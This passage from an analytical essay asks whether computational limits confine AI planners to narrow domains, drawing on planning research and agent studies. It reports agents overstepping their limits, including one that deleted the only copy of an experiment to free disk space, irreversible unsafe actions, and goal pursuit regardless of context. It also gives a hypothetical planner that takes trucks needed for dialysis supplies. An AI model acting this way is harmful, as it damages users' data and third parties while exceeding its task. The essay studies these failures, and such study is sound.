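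Part of this difference may come from the tasks. Benchmark designers choose tasks that someone can complete, while researchers at a company sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Real work also comes with far more irrelevant material than a benchmark task, and much of the relevant information may be unwritten and known only to colleagues. The figures do not separate these causes. To isolate the effect of irrelevant material, researchers could give an agent tasks it already completes reliably, along with larger and larger collections of real company files, while keeping the tasks and the information needed the same. If the success rate held steady as the collection grew a thousandfold, the agent's heuristics would be coping with the growing amount it has to ignore.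 If the rate fell steeply, that would mean the agent's benchmark results depended on someone having already removed the irrelevant material.

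## The argument that heuristic limits confine an AI planner

If AI planners depend on heuristics that work only in some cases, it is tempting to conclude that each planner must stay within a narrow field. A planner built for chemistry would then be no use in finance, and no danger there either. The argument goes as follows:

1. If P differs from NP, no fast method determines relevance correctly in every case.
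2. Any planner that has to act in time therefore relies on restricted heuristics.
3. A restricted heuristic is reliable only on some inputs.
4. The planner's scope, meaning the facts and effects it takes into account, therefore covers only a limited domain.

In the 1990s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made a similar argument about the human mind. They held that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms would have to evaluate every alternative, and that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem. They concluded that the mind must contain many specialised mechanisms, for tasks such as choosing a mate or avoiding predators. Samuels (1998) replied in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* that specialised knowledge would reduce the number of alternatives just as well. In what he calls the Library Model, one general mechanism draws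 on many separate bodies of knowledge, so the mind could work in many fields without a mechanism for each.

### From limited inputs to a limited subject

The theorem about relevance allows a planner to avoid wrong answers by using a method that is always right but sometimes too slow, as satisfiability solvers are. The argument still applies to such a planner if a "restricted heuristic" is any method that fails on some inputs, whether through mistakes or slowness. However, such a method could succeed on nearly all inputs, because a worst-case theorem does not establish how often the method fails.

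The argument's weakest step is the inference from limited inputs to a limited domain. The restrictions that make these problems tractable concern the structure of the input, and the same structure can occur in any subject. For example, the method for finding the most coherent set of beliefs is fast with ten conflicts and impractically slow with hundreds of separate ones, whether the beliefs are about chemical reactions or share prices.

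Structure can also vary within a single subject, making some tasks easy and others hard. Bonet and Geffner show this for block-stacking, using planning width, the number of facts a planner has to track together. Clearing a block has width 1, because the planner removes the blocks above it one at a time and has to track only one fact at each stage, such as which block it is holding. Putting one block on another from a different stack has width 2, because the planner must also keep the first block clear while it uncovers the second. If the goal can be any arrangement of any number of blocks, no fixed width is enough.

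A trained network might still be limited to one subject, because cues it learned from chemistry examples could mislead it in finance. But that limit would come from the training data. Complexity theory does not imply it, and training on other subjects might remove it.

### Adding new heuristics

Even if every heuristic suited only one domain, a planner could use more than one. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write a separate heuristic for each of eight planning domains. Each model produced 25 candidate programs per domain, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. The experiments cost about $7 in total.

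The planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with heuristics from DeepSeek R1, the best model. It solved 243 with FF, a standard general heuristic that ignores that actions can make facts false. In a domain about transporting packages, the planner solved 59 of 90 tasks with R1's heuristic and 29 with FF. In one about robots painting floor tiles, it solved 4 with R1's heuristic and 10 with FF. The system resembles Samuels's library in that one search procedure uses a different heuristic for each domain.

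Heuristics don't have to be specific to a domain, either. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite the code of general heuristics, and kept the versions that did best on ten training domains. On eight other domains, the best new heuristic solved 368 of 720 tasks, while the strongest of 19 human-designed heuristics solved 352. The improvement is modest, and almost half the tasks remained unsolved. But a run cost $16 to $33 in model fees on average, whereas some of the older heuristics took researchers years to develop.

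The best objection is that finding suitable heuristics is itself intractable in general, as Rich and colleagues showed. A planner entering a new field therefore has no guarantee of finding heuristics that work there. But this does not show that any particular field is out of reach. Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution prepared people to configure their own strategies flexibly, in a world "friendly" enough to present mostly solvable tasks. If so, an AI planner might be able to configure its own strategies too.

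### A planner that ignores a port strike

The claim that a planner is confined can mean three very different things: that it models few facts at once, that it can model only some kinds of fact, or that its actions affect only some parts of the world.

Suppose a company's planner has to get 300 containers from a ship to a warehouse by Friday. Its model includes ships, ports, trucks, prices and travel times, but no labour disputes. The ship can unload at Eastport, which is cheaper, or at Westport, a day's sailing away.

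| Day | What the planner represents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Eastport is the cheapest route, so the ship should go there | Dockworkers at Eastport vote to strike |
| Tuesday | The ship is at Eastport, but no containers have come off | The strike begins, and other importers turn to Westport |
| Wednesday | Westport is working and has 300 trucks for hire at double the usual price, so the planner sends the ship there and hires them all | A medical supplier at Westport cannot find a truck for its dialysis fluid |
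| Friday | All 300 containers are at the warehouse | Several clinics postpone treatment |

The planner never represents the strike. It still reaches its goal, with a two-day delay and at higher cost, because the information that Eastport had stopped unloading was enough to find another route. It also leaves patients without treatment, although its model contains no clinics.

The planner models only a few facts at once, and the hardness results give good reason to think that any feasible planner must be selective. But a planner that is selective at each moment can still move between subjects over time. A person who can think about only a few things at once may still deal with a tax return, a leaking pipe and a sick child in one afternoon.

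Showing that the planner can model only some kinds of fact requires the further premise that it cannot acquire new variables. That premise seems false in this example, because the company could add a variable for strikes, or use a language model to read the news and add variables as needed.

Jaeger (2023) defends such a premise in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He argues that an algorithm is confined to a "small world" made up of its instructions, its computing environment and its data. It cannot switch to another way of framing a problem because it has only one frame. He concludes that debates about AI should concentrate on the dangers and opportunities of narrow systems. His argument does not depend on computational hardness, so it would be unaffected if P equalled NP.

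Jaeger could reply that a language model which adds a variable for strikes is only using what was already in its data. But the "small world" of a model trained on a large share of what people have written includes labour disputes, chemistry and finance, so even if it counts as a single frame, it is not a narrow one. The model would still lack some facts, such as a strike vote that nobody has reported, but a person would not know about that either.

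The claim that the planner affects only some parts of the world needs a different premise, that its actions affect nothing outside its model. The example contradicts this, because the planner hires the same trucks that the medical supplier needs. To limit the effects, the company would have to limit what the planner can do, perhaps by letting it hire at most 100 trucks a day. Such a cap works regardless of how well the planner judges relevance.

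### Oversights that accumulate over long plans

The confinement view is most convincing as a claim about what a planner can achieve. A planner has more chances to overlook something in a long plan, and is more likely to do so in an unfamiliar setting, where its heuristics may not fit. Suppose each step carries an independent 1 per cent chance of an oversight that ruins the plan. A plan of 100 steps then succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) says this kind of compounding is why agents that are reliable on short tasks fail almost systematically on long ones.

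Planning can fail even without uncertainty about the world. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that choose one step at a time make short-sighted choices early and rarely recover in fully specified, deterministic environments.

Real agents show the same weakness. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which AI agents wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. In 69.5 per cent of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never solved the task. Errors in software tasks were far from independent, since 40 per cent of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3 per cent of those that followed a correct one. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, without a single decisive mistake.

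This limit is much easier to raise than the limit on exhaustive search. In the simple calculation, a planner with a 1 per cent risk of an oversight at each step completes plans of about 69 steps half the time. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises that length tenfold, to about 693 steps. Agents have recently been completing longer tasks, which suggests that such improvements are possible.

A planner can also recover from an oversight if something alerts it in time. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents overlooked 76 per cent of their mistakes but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents operating computers usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 per cent of their tasks, because their environment made it harder to confirm a repair.

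Changes outside the model that chooses the actions can help too. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, agents recovered much more often when they compared the later consequences of their options before acting. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find errors and used it to choose among an agent's attempts, which raised success on one set of computer tasks from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the same language model completes longer tasks when it has better software for managing its memory, tools and retries. They leave open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

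A planner that achieves less doesn't always do less harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that AI models' errors become less consistent as the models reason for longer, so that repeated attempts at the same task go wrong in different ways. The paper compares such failures to industrial accidents rather than to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. An industrial accident may stop a factory's production and still poison a river.

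### Effects on what the planner leaves out

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe how an agent causes unforeseen effects when its model omits parts of its surroundings that its actions affect. They list computational complexity among the reasons such models are incomplete. The limit that is supposed to confine planners is therefore one cause of these effects.

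Two of their examples involve self-driving cars. In Boston, seagulls standing in the road stopped cars because the cars' software did not include the fact that edging forward would scare the birds away. The missing fact kept the cars from doing their job. But a car whose model does not treat splashing people as undesirable may drive through a puddle at full speed, soak a pedestrian, and still arrive on time. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects often do not interfere with the task, and that designers find such side effects especially hard to anticipate.

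Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent that ran out of disk space while building software. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then finished the job. The evaluation counted the run as a success. They identified 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. These were rare, but none was necessary for the task, 75 per cent were irreversible, and in 97 per cent of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

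AI agents do not reliably hesitate when they lack context. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models 90 computer tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or inappropriate in their context. On average, the models showed "blind goal-directedness", pursuing the goal regardless, in 80.8 per cent of cases. The tasks were meant to provoke this, so the figure does not indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. METR and Redwood Research also found that agents in a 2026 evaluation pursued matters outside their assigned task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

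Feedback corrects some oversights much better than others. In the port example, the planner could change its route because its model included the delay at Eastport, but the model never included the shortage at the clinics. If developers reward a planner only for completed deliveries, training will tend to remove the oversights that delay containers and leave those that harm somebody else. The trained planner would deliver its containers more often but still take the medical supplier's trucks whenever that helped.
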